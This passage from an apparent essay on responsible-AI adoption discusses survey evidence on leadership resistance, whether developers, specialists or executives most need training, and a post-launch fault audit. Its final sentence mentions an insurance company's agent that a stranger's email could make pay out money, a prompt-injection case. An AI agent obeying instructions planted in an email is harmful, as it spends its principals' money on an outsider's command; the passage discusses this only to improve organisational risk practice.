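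One figure from the Ethisphere survey appears to contradict this, but it may measure resistance to using AI rather than resistance to managing its risks. Petre reports that only two of the 134 compliance leaders (1.5%) named resistance from leadership as a barrier to responsible AI adoption, and concludes that "nobody is fighting you". However, Ethisphere's *AI in Ethics & Compliance* (2026) presents the same figure while explaining why compliance departments have been slow to adopt AI themselves. An executive who wants every department to start using AI quickly would not count as resisting adoption, but might still resist a month of testing.

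On this evidence, ordinary developers and managers misuse the tools they have, and their main obstacle is probably a lack of knowledge. Specialists such as those Smith and colleagues studied are probably held back more by a lack of authority and time. If so, a course would suit the developers and managers better than the specialists.

Executives may be the right people to teach. A director may refuse to delay a launch because he doesn't understand the risk, even if his staff see the refusal as a problem of authority. The reviewed studies can rarely show which explanation is right, because they mostly recruited engineers, designers and responsible-AI specialists. Deng and colleagues list executives among the people researchers should study more. Companies also appear to offer executives little separate training. Only 1% reported training aimed mainly at leaders, although some leaders may attend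 the general courses.

For each serious fault that appeared after a launch, a company could check whether anyone had raised the problem beforehand. If nobody had noticed most of the faults, its staff probably need better training or better tests. If staff had reported most of them and their superiors had launched anyway, the company should ask the superiors why. The sales director at the insurance company might answer that he knew about the problem but had a target to meet, or that he had no idea a stranger's email could make the agent pay out money, which a course could fix.
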